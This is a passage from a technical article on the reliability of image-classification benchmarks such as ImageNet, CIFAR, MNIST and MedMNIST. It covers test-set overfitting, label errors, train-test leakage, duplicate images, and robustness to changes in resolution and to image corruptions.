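A slope above 1 means each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old images came with a gain of more than one point on the new ones. Recht and colleagues took this as evidence against overfitting, because later models kept or extended their lead over earlier ones.

The steep slope on CIFAR-10 is partly a ceiling effect. Good models have little room to differ on easy images and more room on harder ones. To illustrate how a straight line could arise, Recht and colleagues described a simple model in which every image has a difficulty and every classifier a skill. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution, then

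Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, u is 1 and v is negative. VGG's two scores then give a v of −0.44, which predicts a new accuracy of 73.2% for random features and 95.6% for the best model, compared with measured figures of 73.1% and 95.5%. A uniform increase in difficulty therefore accounts for these results almost exactly. If the best model had owed its lead to reuse of the old test set, its new accuracy would have been lower.

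The replication can't rule out every kind of overfitting. Recht and colleagues acknowledged that reusing the test set might have inflated all the models' scores by a similar amount without changing their ranking. And because the replication copied the old labelling procedure, a model that has learned the procedure's quirks will benefit from them on both test sets. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the original ImageNet images with a more robust procedure and found that recent models had gained substantially less than the old labels suggested.

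### Were the new ImageNet images harder?

Recht and colleagues thought the new images were probably harder because of small differences in how people had selected them. They built two more test sets from the same Flickr pool to test the effect of selection. Average accuracy was 3.2 points below the original on images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 2.1 points above it on the most frequently selected images in each class. It had been 11.8 points below on the matched set, so the selection rule alone could move the average by about 14 points.

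Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to the matching of selection frequencies. With only about ten workers per image, a selection frequency is a noisy measurement. Flickr search results include many poor examples, so a new image that seven or eight workers out of ten selected probably had a slightly lower true frequency. An ImageNet picture with the same result had already passed an earlier selection, so its true frequency was probably higher than the new image's. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins have the same record as coins that always land heads, but further flips would show the difference.

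In their simplest model, a share n/(n + c) of the new test set follows ImageNet's distribution of selection frequencies and the rest follows the unfiltered pool's, where n is the number of workers per image and c depends on the pool. With c = 4, a value they use for illustration, 29% of the new set would in effect be unfiltered with ten workers per image, and 9% with 40.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each image again. The new images had a slightly higher average selection frequency than the originals in the 2019 measurements (73% against 71%), but a lower one in the new measurements (80.7% against 85.2%). After correcting for this difference and for the remaining noise, the team estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop were unexplained. The 2019 data also suggested that noise contributed to the drop, which grew from 12 to 14 points when the team used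 five workers' judgements per image instead of ten.

The correction also lowered the slope from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09. This removes later models' apparent extra gain on the new images. The interval still allows for mild overfitting, since at its lower end, 0.92, a ten-point gain on the old images would correspond to about nine points on the new ones. But Recht and colleagues' case against serious overfitting doesn't depend on the size of the drop. The corrected scores still lie close to a line, with no sign that later models gained much less. The two teams also agree that selection made the new images harder, and the correction mainly shows how this happened.

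Others have looked for the cause in the labels or in the original images. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* that the new images more often show several objects, so models lose points for naming one that is present but isn't the assigned label. When they gave 315 models credit for every valid label, the gap shrank substantially. Shirali and Hardt suspect in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* that the original images are unusually easy. They rebuilt ImageNet by searching image captions, without choosing pictures by their appearance, and ImageNet models did significantly worse on the result. They argue that choosing the original images by eye had favoured stereotypical examples.

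### Kaggle's public and private scores

Kaggle's competitions avoid most of these difficulties. The company divides each hidden test set, usually at random, into a public part that produces scores during the contest and a private part that decides the winner. A gap between the two scores can then come only from overfitting or chance. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) compared the scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

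They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In 33 of them, public and private accuracy were nearly equal across the range of submissions. The organisers of the other competition confirmed that their split had not been properly random. Among the top 10% of submissions, which entrants had probably tuned most, the gaps in the largest competitions were at most about one percentage point. Many gaps were still larger than chance alone would produce, especially among the top submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred.

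Five competitions had larger average gaps. One had the faulty split, and three had a public or private test set of 90 to 209 examples. The fifth had about 4,000 examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting. BreastMNIST has 156 and RetinaMNIST has 400.

Individual entrants can still overfit badly. In a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson particle, one team led the public ranking but finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. Most entrants have good reason not to do this, because only the private score counts. MNIST has no private score, so the Kaggle results are less reassuring about MNIST records.

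### Rankings on very different datasets

All these replications tried to stay close to the original data, whereas Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, deliberately departed from it. They chose 1,000 classes that do not occur in ImageNet and took 1,000 web images for each by comparing captions with dictionary definitions, without human checks of the labels. They trained nine network designs, ranging from AlexNet to recent ones, from scratch on these images. They gave every design the same tuning budget to avoid steering the results towards the known ImageNet ranking.

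The best design reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 85% on ImageNet, but all nine ranked in the same order on both datasets. Their improvements over AlexNet were also nearly proportional to those on ImageNet, with a correlation of 0.99. This is strong evidence about major advances but weaker evidence about small differences, because the nine designs were milestones, most of which differed clearly in accuracy.

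Rankings carry over less well to images collected for a practical purpose than to images taken from the web. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) found that a model's average accuracy on all but one of these practical datasets helped predict its success on the remaining one, even after taking its ImageNet accuracy into account. ImageNet therefore misses something these tasks have in common. This matters for medical images, which usually come from clinics and laboratories.

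Absolute scores are much more fragile than rankings. Salaudeen and Hardt cite a drop of 40 to 45 points for ImageNet models on ObjectNet, a set of photographs with varied viewpoints, backgrounds and rotations. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that most techniques meant to make models robust did not help with natural differences in data. Training on larger and more varied data sometimes helped, but left most of the gap. By comparison, errors on MNIST's recovered digits rose by less than half a point for every method, so even if reuse caused the whole increase, its effect was small.

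## Audits of images and labels

A new test set made by the old procedure can repeat its mistakes, and finding them requires checking the images and labels directly. Audits of widely used datasets have found wrong labels, duplicate photographs and offensive categories.

### Wrong labels in test sets

Few teams can afford to check every label in a large dataset by hand. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, therefore let a program choose which labels people should check in ten popular datasets of images, text and sound. The method, called confident learning, works as follows:

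1. A model estimates the probability of each class for every test example. It must not have trained on that example, so the team usually trained it on some of the test examples and had it predict the others, in rotation.
2. From these probabilities, the program estimates how often examples of each true class have each label. It assumes that mistakes depend only on the class. A tiger is more likely to have the label "cheetah" than "CD player", but one tiger is as likely to be mislabelled as another.
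3. The program adds up the shares in which the true class and the label differ. If the total is 3% of 10,000 examples, about 300 labels are probably wrong.
4. It flags the 300 examples whose given label looks least likely compared with the best alternative.

Five workers on Mechanical Turk then judged each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they judged only a sample. They could choose the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. The team counted the given label as wrong if fewer than three workers chose it alone. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong.

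| Test set | Flagged | Confirmed as wrong | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |

The label error rate averaged 3.3% across the ten datasets and was highest, at 10.1%, for a collection of quick sketches. These are minimum estimates because the workers saw only flagged examples. Experts later checked 1,000 unflagged ImageNet pictures and found problems with 16% of them, so Northcutt and colleagues put ImageNet's real error rate closer to 20%. But in more than half of those cases, the original label and the alternative were both correct. Only 3.2% of the unflagged pictures clearly deserved the alternative label.

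MNIST has just 15 wrong labels, but the best programs now make only about 13 errors. For ten of the 15 digits, most workers preferred the model's suggestion to the original label. If those workers were right, a program that read every digit correctly would still be marked wrong on at least ten digits. The program that set the 2020 record of nine errors would then have matched at least one wrong label.

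### When wrong labels change the ranking

Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall order of the 34 ImageNet models and 13 CIFAR-10 models that Northcutt and colleagues compared. The order changed a lot when they scored the models only on mislabelled images with a clear correction. NASNet, a large network, ranked first of the 34 ImageNet models on the original labels of these images and 29th on the corrected ones. The much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned some of the annotators' typical mistakes.

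Part of this reversal may come from how the team selected the images. A ResNet-50 flagged the ImageNet examples, and an image counted as correctable only if most workers preferred the label this network predicted. Networks that tend to make similar predictions to ResNet-50, as ResNet-18 probably does, therefore had an advantage.

Northcutt and colleagues also simulated noisier test sets by removing correctly labelled images. On ImageNet, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 once the share of correctable images rose from 2.9% to about 9%. On CIFAR-10, the smaller of two VGG networks overtook the larger after a rise of about five points. CIFAR-10 has only 18 correctable images, or 0.2%, so the share would have to grow more than twentyfold, although the researchers call such increases slight. Their warning about label errors applies better to a company's own hastily labelled data than to CIFAR-10.

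Collecting several labels per image can be a poor use of money if the only aim is to find the better of two models. Suppose a team can pay for 1,500 yes-or-no labels and each annotator is right 80% of the time. The team could label 1,500 images once each, or label 500 images three times each and take a majority vote. The vote would be right 89.6% of the time, but Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that single labels are more likely to identify the better model if the budget is large enough.

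If one model is more accurate than another by ε, and each label is right with probability q, the expected gap between their measured scores is

(2q − 1)ε

The gap is 0.6ε with single labels and about 0.79ε with the vote, so voting makes it 1.32 times as large. But with a third as many images, the random variation in the gap is about √3, or 1.73, times as large. Three votes can make the gap at most 1.5 times as large for any value of q, so the added variation always outweighs the larger gap. Dorner and Hardt's full proof covers any odd number of votes. They also calculated exact probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of settings with smaller budgets, and single labels were consistently best.

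The scores themselves would still be wrong. In this example, a model with a true accuracy of 90% would score about 74% on single labels. The proof also assumes that labels are at least as reliable on images that only the better model gets right as on images that only the worse model gets right. This assumption can fail if the worse model has learned the annotators' mistakes, as NASNet may have. Testing on more images may then only make it more likely that the worse model is chosen.

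Dorner and Hardt assume that unlabelled images cost almost nothing, but a hospital with 780 breast scans can't easily get 1,500 more. They also consider only two classes, and whether the result holds for more is an open question. Checking the labels carefully is therefore still worthwhile for a small medical test set.

### The same skin lesion in training and test

DermaMNIST, the skin dataset in MedMNIST, has a different fault. Its source, HAM10000, contains 10,015 photographs of moles and other skin lesions from clinics in Australia and Austria. Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, point out that the photographs show only 7,470 different lesions. Doctors photographed 1,956 of these lesions more than once, from different angles or at different magnifications.

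MedMNIST's makers divided DermaMNIST by image, so photographs of the same lesion could end up in different sets. The downloadable data contains no file names, so Abhishek and colleagues got them from the makers and compared them with HAM10000's list of lesions. They found 641 lesions in both the training and test sets and 332 in both the training and validation sets, with some lesions counted in both groups. In all, 1,006 lesions, or 13%, were in more than one set.

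The auditors also checked HAM10000's own lesion numbers for errors. They had a program rank all pairs of images by similarity and went through the 1,000 most similar pairs. Eighteen pairs showed the same lesion under two numbers, and seven of these pairs were split between DermaMNIST's sets.

They then made two new versions. In DermaMNIST-C, the corrected version, if a lesion had images in the training set, they moved its validation and test images there too. DermaMNIST-E, the extended version, uses all 10,015 images for training. Its validation and test images come from a 2018 competition in which HAM10000 was the training set. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 at 28 by 28 pixels.

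| Version | Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DermaMNIST | 7,007 | 2,005 | 73.5% |
| DermaMNIST-C | 8,215 | 1,227 | 82.5% |
| DermaMNIST-E | 10,015 | 1,511 | 67.6% |

Accuracy rose by nine points after the correction, although removing a leak should make a test harder. Chance can't explain such a large difference with test sets of this size. But the correction also enlarged the training set by 17% and shrank the test set by 778 images, or 39%. The lesions left in the test set may be easier to diagnose, for instance if doctors take more photographs of doubtful ones, although the auditors describe the mix of diagnoses as similar.

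The drop to 67.6% doesn't isolate the leak's effect either. The competition's organisers deliberately included test images unlike the training data, so the score also reflects distribution shift. Abhishek and colleagues strongly suspect that the leak inflated the original scores, but they warn against comparing the original and corrected versions.

To measure the inflation, researchers would have to keep the test images fixed and change only the leak. They could choose several hundred lesions with at least two photographs and put one photograph of each in the test set. One model would train on data that included the other photographs of those lesions. A second model would train on the same number of images with the same mix of diagnoses, but with photographs of unrelated lesions replacing the other photographs of the test lesions. The difference between the two scores, averaged over several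 random draws, would be the effect of the leak. If the leak raised accuracy by ten points on the affected images, and these made up 39% of the original test set, the published accuracy would be about four points too high.

The audit also covered the "224-pixel" baselines, for which MedMNIST's makers had enlarged the 28-pixel images by copying each pixel into an eight-by-eight block, leaving them visibly blocky. Abhishek and colleagues instead shrank the original 600-by-450-pixel photographs directly to 224. On the corrected version, ResNet-18 gained 2.2 points from these sharper images. But it had gained 1.9 points on the original version from enlargement alone, so a higher score at 224 pixels does not by itself show that the extra detail helped.

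### Near-copies in CIFAR

To help measure the effect of repeated images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, used a network to find the most similar training image for each test image. One person then inspected the pairs, starting with the most similar, and stopped after 20 clearly different pairs in a row. Most of the repeats were versions of the same photograph with different colours, scale or position, so a search for identical files would have missed them.

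Barz and Denzler found that 286 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 and 891 of the 10,000 in CIFAR-100 had a near-copy in the training set. Their headline figures of 3.3% and 10% also include repeats within the test set. Recht and colleagues had estimated CIFAR-10's share at 8%, so the result apparently depends on how similar two images must be to count as near-copies.

A 110-layer ResNet had an error rate of 0% on CIFAR-10's repeated images and 5.3% on the whole test set. On CIFAR-100, its error rate was 2.9% on the repeated images and 26.1% overall. Barz and Denzler then replaced all the repeats with new images from Tiny Images, CIFAR's source, and tested six networks. Error rates rose by an average of 0.41 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points on CIFAR-100. The networks' ranking stayed the same on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the only change was that two networks whose error rates had differed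 by 0.01 points swapped places.

Even these increases probably overstate the effect of memorising. The ResNet made 51 more errors on the new CIFAR-10 test set, which replaced 325 of the original images. If the replacements had been as hard as the other test images, one would expect fewer than 20 extra errors. The new images were probably harder than average, as in Recht and colleagues' replication, although Barz and Denzler had tried to avoid this.

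Near-copies may matter less for models trained on much larger collections. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) describes networks first trained on about 300 million images. Removing test images with near-copies in that collection barely changed the scores. Some researchers remove the copies before training as a precaution. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) used Tiny Images as extra training data after removing about 24,000 near-copies of CIFAR-10's test images and 60,000 of CIFAR-100's.

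### Labels taken from X-ray reports

ChestMNIST's labels come from ChestX-ray14, whose makers used software to extract them from radiologists' reports. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, Oakden-Rayner (2019), a radiologist, checked these labels against the X-rays, looking at 50 images for each label. Under his lenient rule, a label was right if the finding was at all plausible, and his clinical rule was closer to normal practice. The table shows how often some of the labels were right, along with the dataset makers' estimates from comparing labels with reports.

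| Label | Right, lenient rule | Right, clinical rule | Makers' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | not given |
| Fibrosis | 46% | 26% | not given |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% | 66% |
| Enlarged heart | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Nodule | 76% | 64% | 96% |
| No finding | 76% | 62% | 87% |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |

With 50 images per label, the 95% confidence interval is up to about ±14 points, and a second radiologist might have judged some images differently. But the low figure for emphysema is clearly not due to chance. "Emphysema" can mean damaged lungs or air trapped under the skin, and the software did not distinguish between them. In 86% of the images labelled "emphysema", the air was under the skin.

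Most of the other errors probably come from the reports. Radiologists write for the doctor who ordered the X-ray, so they often leave out findings that the doctor already knows or doesn't need. They may write only that nothing has changed since the last report. Even software that reads every report perfectly would therefore produce wrong labels. Oakden-Rayner checked only findings that the labels listed as present, so his percentages don't include findings missing from the labels, such as the many unlabeled hernias he noticed.

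A correct label can also be misleading. Pneumothorax is air around the lung, which can make the lung collapse, and doctors often treat it with a chest drain. Of the images with this label, 80% showed a drain, often with no other visible sign of the condition. A model could therefore score well by recognising drains, but that would not help patients who have not been treated yet. Among the images without a drain, only 60% of the labels were right, though this figure is based on about ten images.

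Collecting more images with one label each would not fix these errors. Dorner and Hardt's argument holds only if each label is more likely to be right than wrong, and most of the emphysema labels are wrong. A model that repeats these errors can score well on a test set that contains them, even if it would perform badly in a clinic.

Training methods designed for wrong labels help only partly. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on seven medical datasets. Four came from MedMNIST, including DermaMNIST, and the team changed some of their labels, either at random or to a plausible class chosen using a trained model. The other three already contained real labelling errors. All the methods had been developed mainly for ordinary photographs, and their performance dropped substantially when many labels were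 wrong or the errors were real. The experiments treated MedMNIST's original labels as correct, so they can't measure how many of those are wrong.

### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

The makers of Tiny Images took their search terms from WordNet, a database of English words that includes slurs, so the dataset included slurs too. More than a decade after the images were collected, *Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) reported racist and misogynistic terms among the labels, with pictures of people attached. It also objected that nobody had asked the people in the pictures for consent. The dataset's makers estimated that 23% of the images had people in them.

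After press coverage of the findings, the makers apologised and permanently withdrew the dataset. In a statement that The Next Web (2020) reprinted, they wrote that the images are so small that "it can be difficult for people to visually recognize its content". They concluded that even a manual check could not guarantee removing every offensive picture.

CIFAR-10 remains available. Its ten classes are animals and vehicles, and students checked every image, so it did not inherit the offensive labels. But researchers can no longer get new images officially from its source, Tiny Images. Recht and colleagues' new test set and Barz and Denzler's replacement images both came from there, so repeating either project would now require an old copy of a dataset whose makers have asked people to stop using it.

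### Why faults are hard to see in small, repackaged images

Small images also make medical labels hard to audit. Oakden-Rayner checked labels against X-rays of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. A radiologist could not repeat that check on ChestMNIST, where a one-centimetre nodule is smaller than a pixel. When a small image doesn't show the finding on its label, a person looking at it can't tell whether the label is wrong or the detail was lost.

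Repackaging also separates the images from their records. HAM10000 gives a lesion number for each photograph, so users can tell which photographs show the same lesion, but DermaMNIST provides only tiny images and class numbers. Users without medical training are the least likely to notice a problem. By November 2024, the two main MedMNIST papers had 995 citations, according to Abhishek and colleagues.

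Programs can search small images for faults, but they miss some kinds. Confident learning flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions. If most "emphysema" labels are wrong in the same way, a model trained on them will probably learn the mistake and predict the same wrong labels. Similarity searches find copies of one photograph more easily than different photographs of one lesion, which can look very different when the angle or magnification changes. These searches also produce false alarms. Among the 501st to 600th most similar pairs in HAM10000, 64 had different lesion numbers, and all 64 showed different lesions.

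The best time to look for these faults is before shrinking the images, while the full-size pictures and patient records are still together. Oakden-Rayner recommends that dataset makers have an expert inspect a sample of the images, then publish the results and the exact rules for each label with the data. Including an anonymous patient or lesion number with every small image would let users check the split.

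## Controlled experiments on resolution, image quality and source

Correcting DermaMNIST changed both its training and its test images. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one thing, such as image size, and keep everything else the same.

### Ten networks at four image sizes

Doerrich and colleagues tested the effect of image size on MedMNIST+, which offers the twelve flat datasets at 28, 64, 128 and 224 pixels per side. They compared ten networks, five of them convolutional. The other five were vision transformers, which divide an image into squares and learn how to combine information from them. All ten had already learned from large collections of other images, a step known as pretraining. The team used each network in three ways:

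- Full training adjusts every weight in the network to the medical images.
- Linear probing leaves the network unchanged and trains only a new last layer on the features it computes.
- The nearest-neighbour method involves no further training. It finds the 11 training images with the most similar features to the test image and takes a majority vote of their labels.

The table shows the average accuracy of four of the networks over the twelve datasets. VGG16 and DenseNet-121 are convolutional, while ViT and DINO are transformers that have the same design but were pretrained differently.

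| Method | Network | 28 | 64 | 128 | 224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | VGG16 | 82.3% | 85.3% | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Full training | DenseNet-121 | 80.3% | 84.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| Full training | ViT | 78.2% | 83.2% | 84.9% | 86.1% |
| Full training | DINO | 78.5% | 82.1% | 84.3% | 84.8% |
| Linear probing | DenseNet-121 | 72.1% | 78.0% | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Linear probing | DINO | 78.2% | 82.7% | 84.5% | 85.1% |
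| Nearest neighbours | DenseNet-121 | 67.1% | 71.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | DINO | 73.6% | 79.4% | 81.2% | 81.9% |

Accuracy gains shrank as image resolution increased. Averaged over the ten fully trained networks, accuracy rose by 4.1 points from 28 to 64 pixels, 2.1 points from 64 to 128, and 0.5 points from 128 to 224. *MoPET* (2026), which adapts foundation models to MedMNIST, also found only small gains from 128 to 224 pixels, and no model gained more than 1.46 points on average.

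An average over twelve datasets can hide larger gains on some of them. TissueMNIST's larger versions contain no extra detail because its source images are tiny. Accuracy on ChestMNIST hardly varies between models.

With full training, the convolutional networks were usually the most accurate. When the team left the pretrained weights unchanged, DINO led at every size. DINO is pretrained without labels by learning to produce similar features for different views of the same photograph, and these features were useful for medical images too.

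One result suggests that full training didn't suit the transformers. At 64 pixels and above, DINO was slightly more accurate when only a new last layer was trained than after full training, even though full training starts from the same weights and can adjust all of them.

*Rethinking Foundation Models for Medical Image Classification through a Benchmark Study*, by Fuping Wu and Bartłomiej Papież, offers a likely explanation for the convolutional networks' lead, which seems to have depended largely on the learning rate. This rate controls the size of each adjustment during training, and Doerrich and colleagues had used the same one for all ten networks. Wu and Papież tried three rates per network and found that most transformers needed one ten times smaller. With suitable rates, ViT's accuracy on BreastMNIST rose from 83.8% to 91.7%, and DINO's on DermaMNIST rose from 81.3% to 89.4%. Transformers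 then had most of the best scores across the twelve datasets. Reporting the best of three rates raises every network's score a little, but probably not by eight points on DermaMNIST's 2,005 test images.

Training settings such as batch size and normalisation can affect accuracy more than image size does. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026), a convolutional network's accuracy rose from 95.0% to 95.9% when the images grew from 224 to 448 pixels. It fell to 94.2% at 448 pixels when the researchers switched to the batch size and normalisation used for another model.

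### Why small images suit prototyping but not diagnosis

Small images are usually enough for comparing models, since the ranking of Doerrich and colleagues' networks hardly changed with image size. Networks that accept small images directly can also train much faster on them, because an image of 28 by 28 pixels has one sixty-fourth as many pixels as one of 224 by 224.

Some of the accuracy lost at 28 pixels may have come from how the study fitted small images to the pretrained networks. The team padded every smaller image with black to 224 by 224 pixels, so a 28-pixel image filled less than 2% of the area. On DermaMNIST, Wu and Papież found that with full training, enlarging the small images generally gave better results than padding them.

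Two models can score closer together on small images than on larger ones, even if their ranking stays the same. In *Promise and Limits of Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Medical Vision Transformers*, Shehu, Flomo and colleagues (2026) compared a very small transformer with a ResNet-18 on DermaMNIST. The ResNet's accuracy rose from 77.4% at 28 pixels to 90.0% at 224, while the transformer's stayed between 71.7% and 73.6% at every size, so the gap grew from 4.7 to 16.4 percentage points.

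The leak in DermaMNIST may account for part of the ResNet's gain, since sharper photographs could make it easier to recognise a lesion that also appears in the training set. After Abhishek and colleagues removed the leak, their ResNet-18 gained only 2.2 points from the same change in image size. The two teams trained their networks differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

For diagnosis, the number of errors matters as well as the ranking. DenseNet-121 mislabelled 19.7% of images at 28 pixels and 12.9% at 224, so it made about 50% more errors on the smaller images. Some tasks also need more than 224 pixels. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) reports an advantage at 512 pixels for adults' chest X-rays and rarely any further gain at 1,024. The size a particular diagnosis requires therefore cannot be inferred from a plateau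 at 128 pixels in an average over twelve datasets.

### Sharp training images and blurred test images

A network can also fail because its training and test images differ in sharpness. *A Shared-Backbone Approach for Multi-Task MedMNIST Classification* describes such a failure in the Kaggle competition on eleven MedMNIST datasets. The team trained its network on 64-pixel images from MedMNIST+, then enlarged the competition's 28-pixel test images to 64 pixels. The enlarged images contained less detail than the training images. The validation images were as sharp as the training images, so the validation scores looked fine.

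On the test images, the score fell to 0.568. The team then made its training images the same way as the test images, by enlarging 28-pixel ones. Although these training images had less detail, the score rose to 0.733 because they matched the test images.

The score is the harmonic mean of the macro-F1 values for each dataset. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over all classes. F1 for a class combines the share of its images that the model identifies correctly with the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct. Macro-F1 rose from 0.54 to 0.91 on PathMNIST, but only from 0.34 to 0.40 on RetinaMNIST.

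The first run was preliminary, so other settings may have differed too. In the team's later tests, however, changing the dataset sampling and label smoothing shifted this pretrained network's score by at most 0.014.

### Damaged digits

Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, altered MNIST's test digits to measure how well networks classify poor images. They began with 31 kinds of alteration, including noise, blur and scribbles, and adjusted the strength of each so that networks made errors but people could still read the digit. They kept 15 that covered a wide range of failures, each at a single strength. The table shows the accuracy of a simple convolutional network trained on normal digits.

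| Alteration | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.2% |
| Shot noise (random specks) | 98.3% |
| Rotation | 93.7% |
| Fog | 91.7% |
| Inverted stripe through the centre | 91.5% |
| Only the edges of the strokes | 67.2% |
| Shift away from the centre | 56.3% |

Mu and Gilmer report an average accuracy of 91.2%, but this includes the unaltered digits. Over the 15 alterations alone, the average is 90.7%, which means about twelve times as many errors as on unaltered digits. More than half of these errors come from the shifted digits and the edge images. MNIST's makers centred every digit, which probably explains why a network trained on them has trouble with shifted ones.

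The network could handle any single alteration it had trained on. After training on shifted digits, for example, it classified 99.1% of them correctly. But training on 30 of the 31 alterations and testing on the remaining one raised average accuracy only from 90.4% to 91.7%, so training on known alterations helped little with unfamiliar ones.

The 90.7% also isn't an estimate of accuracy on real scans. Mu and Gilmer chose the alterations partly because networks fail on them, and a real scanner might produce mostly mild noise.

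### Damaged medical images

Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024), in *MedMNIST-C*, started from the 224-pixel images and matched the alterations to the kind of image. Blood-cell images get stain deposits and air bubbles, skin photographs get black corners and printed characters, and X-rays get several kinds of noise. Each alteration comes in five strengths. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, over all twelve datasets.

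| Network | Normal images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.8% | 59.4% |
| ViT | 78.9% | 72.0% |
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 56.2% |

ViT ranked third on normal images but first by six points on altered ones, while DenseNet-121 fell from second to fourth. Someone who chose a network by its score on normal images could therefore pick one that performs poorly on altered ones.

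Small images may also be a poor guide to robustness. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) introduced ImageNet-C, the template for both of these altered test sets. It reports that results on altered 32-pixel images did not predict robustness on larger ones.

Di Salvo and colleagues also used the alterations to train a ResNet-18. This raised its AUC on altered images by an average of 9.2 points when training included the same kinds of alteration as the test. When training left out the kind being tested, for example by using every kind except blur before a test on blur, the gain was 4.0 points. RandAugment, a general method that alters training images at random, raised AUC by 3.9 points.

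### The 2026 stress tests

Two teams used MedMNIST-C in 2026 and got very different results on PathMNIST. Shehu and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 at 28 pixels and reported ordinary accuracy. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues tested a WideResNet at 32 pixels and reported balanced accuracy.

| Team | Dataset | Normal images | Altered images |
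|---|---|---|---|
| Shehu and colleagues | BloodMNIST | 96.3% | 72.5% |
| Shehu and colleagues | PathMNIST | 90.6% | 79.1% |
| Mouton and colleagues | PathMNIST | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Mouton and colleagues | OCTMNIST | 82.9% | 27.7% |

OCTMNIST has four classes, so 27.7% is barely better than guessing. PathMNIST's classes are fairly even in size, so the choice of measure can't explain the gap of more than 50 points between the teams. Training probably explains much of it. Shehu and colleagues started with a network pretrained on photographs and varied the colours of the PathMNIST training images. Mouton and colleagues trained theirs from scratch, without preparing it for the alterations. A drop on MedMNIST-C therefore depends on how the network was trained as well as on its design.

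Accuracy also depends on the strength of the alterations. On BloodMNIST, the ResNet-18's accuracy was 89.6% at the mildest level and 58.8% at the strongest. On DermaMNIST at the strongest level, three small convolutional networks did worse than a program that always answers "mole".

Mouton and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which trains a model on images with tiny changes designed to cause errors. This raised balanced accuracy on altered OCTMNIST images from 27.7% to 60.9%, but lowered it on normal ones from 82.9% to 72.6%. On MNIST-C, three adversarially trained networks made more than twice as many errors as the ordinary one.

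This is probably because MNIST's pixels are nearly all black or white. A network can resist tiny changes by treating every pixel as one or the other, but this strategy fails when the whole image is brightened. One of these networks classified only 10.4% of brightened digits correctly, about the same as guessing. A defence that fails on MNIST may therefore still work on medical images.

*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) tests models on MedMNIST images altered in random, natural ways and argues that this is more practical than looking for the worst possible change.

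*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* shows why the share of its normal score that a model keeps on altered images can be misleading. The paper compares four small models trained on only 50 images per class. One, ABMIL, kept 96% of its normal score, and another, ZACH-ViT, kept 92%. But ABMIL started from a much lower score on BloodMNIST, where its macro-F1 on unaltered images was only 0.23, compared with 0.60 for ZACH-ViT.

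Poor images can also make a model's confidence misleading. *MedQ-Deg* (2026) tested models that take images and text, using 18 kinds of image damage at three strengths that radiologists had checked. As the damage increased, the models became less accurate but stayed very confident.

### Training on MNIST and testing on SVHN

A more drastic experiment changes the source of the images. MNIST and SVHN both contain the digits 0 to 9, so a network trained on one can classify images from the other. In *The Hidden Perception Constraint in Task-Aware Compression* (2026), a network trained on 8,000 MNIST images reached 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, and a network of the same design trained on 8,000 SVHN images reached 92.1% on SVHN.

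Scores across the two datasets are far lower:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy in different experiments |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | MNIST | 54.9%, 60.3%, 70.1% |
| MNIST | SVHN | 16.2%, 34.9% |

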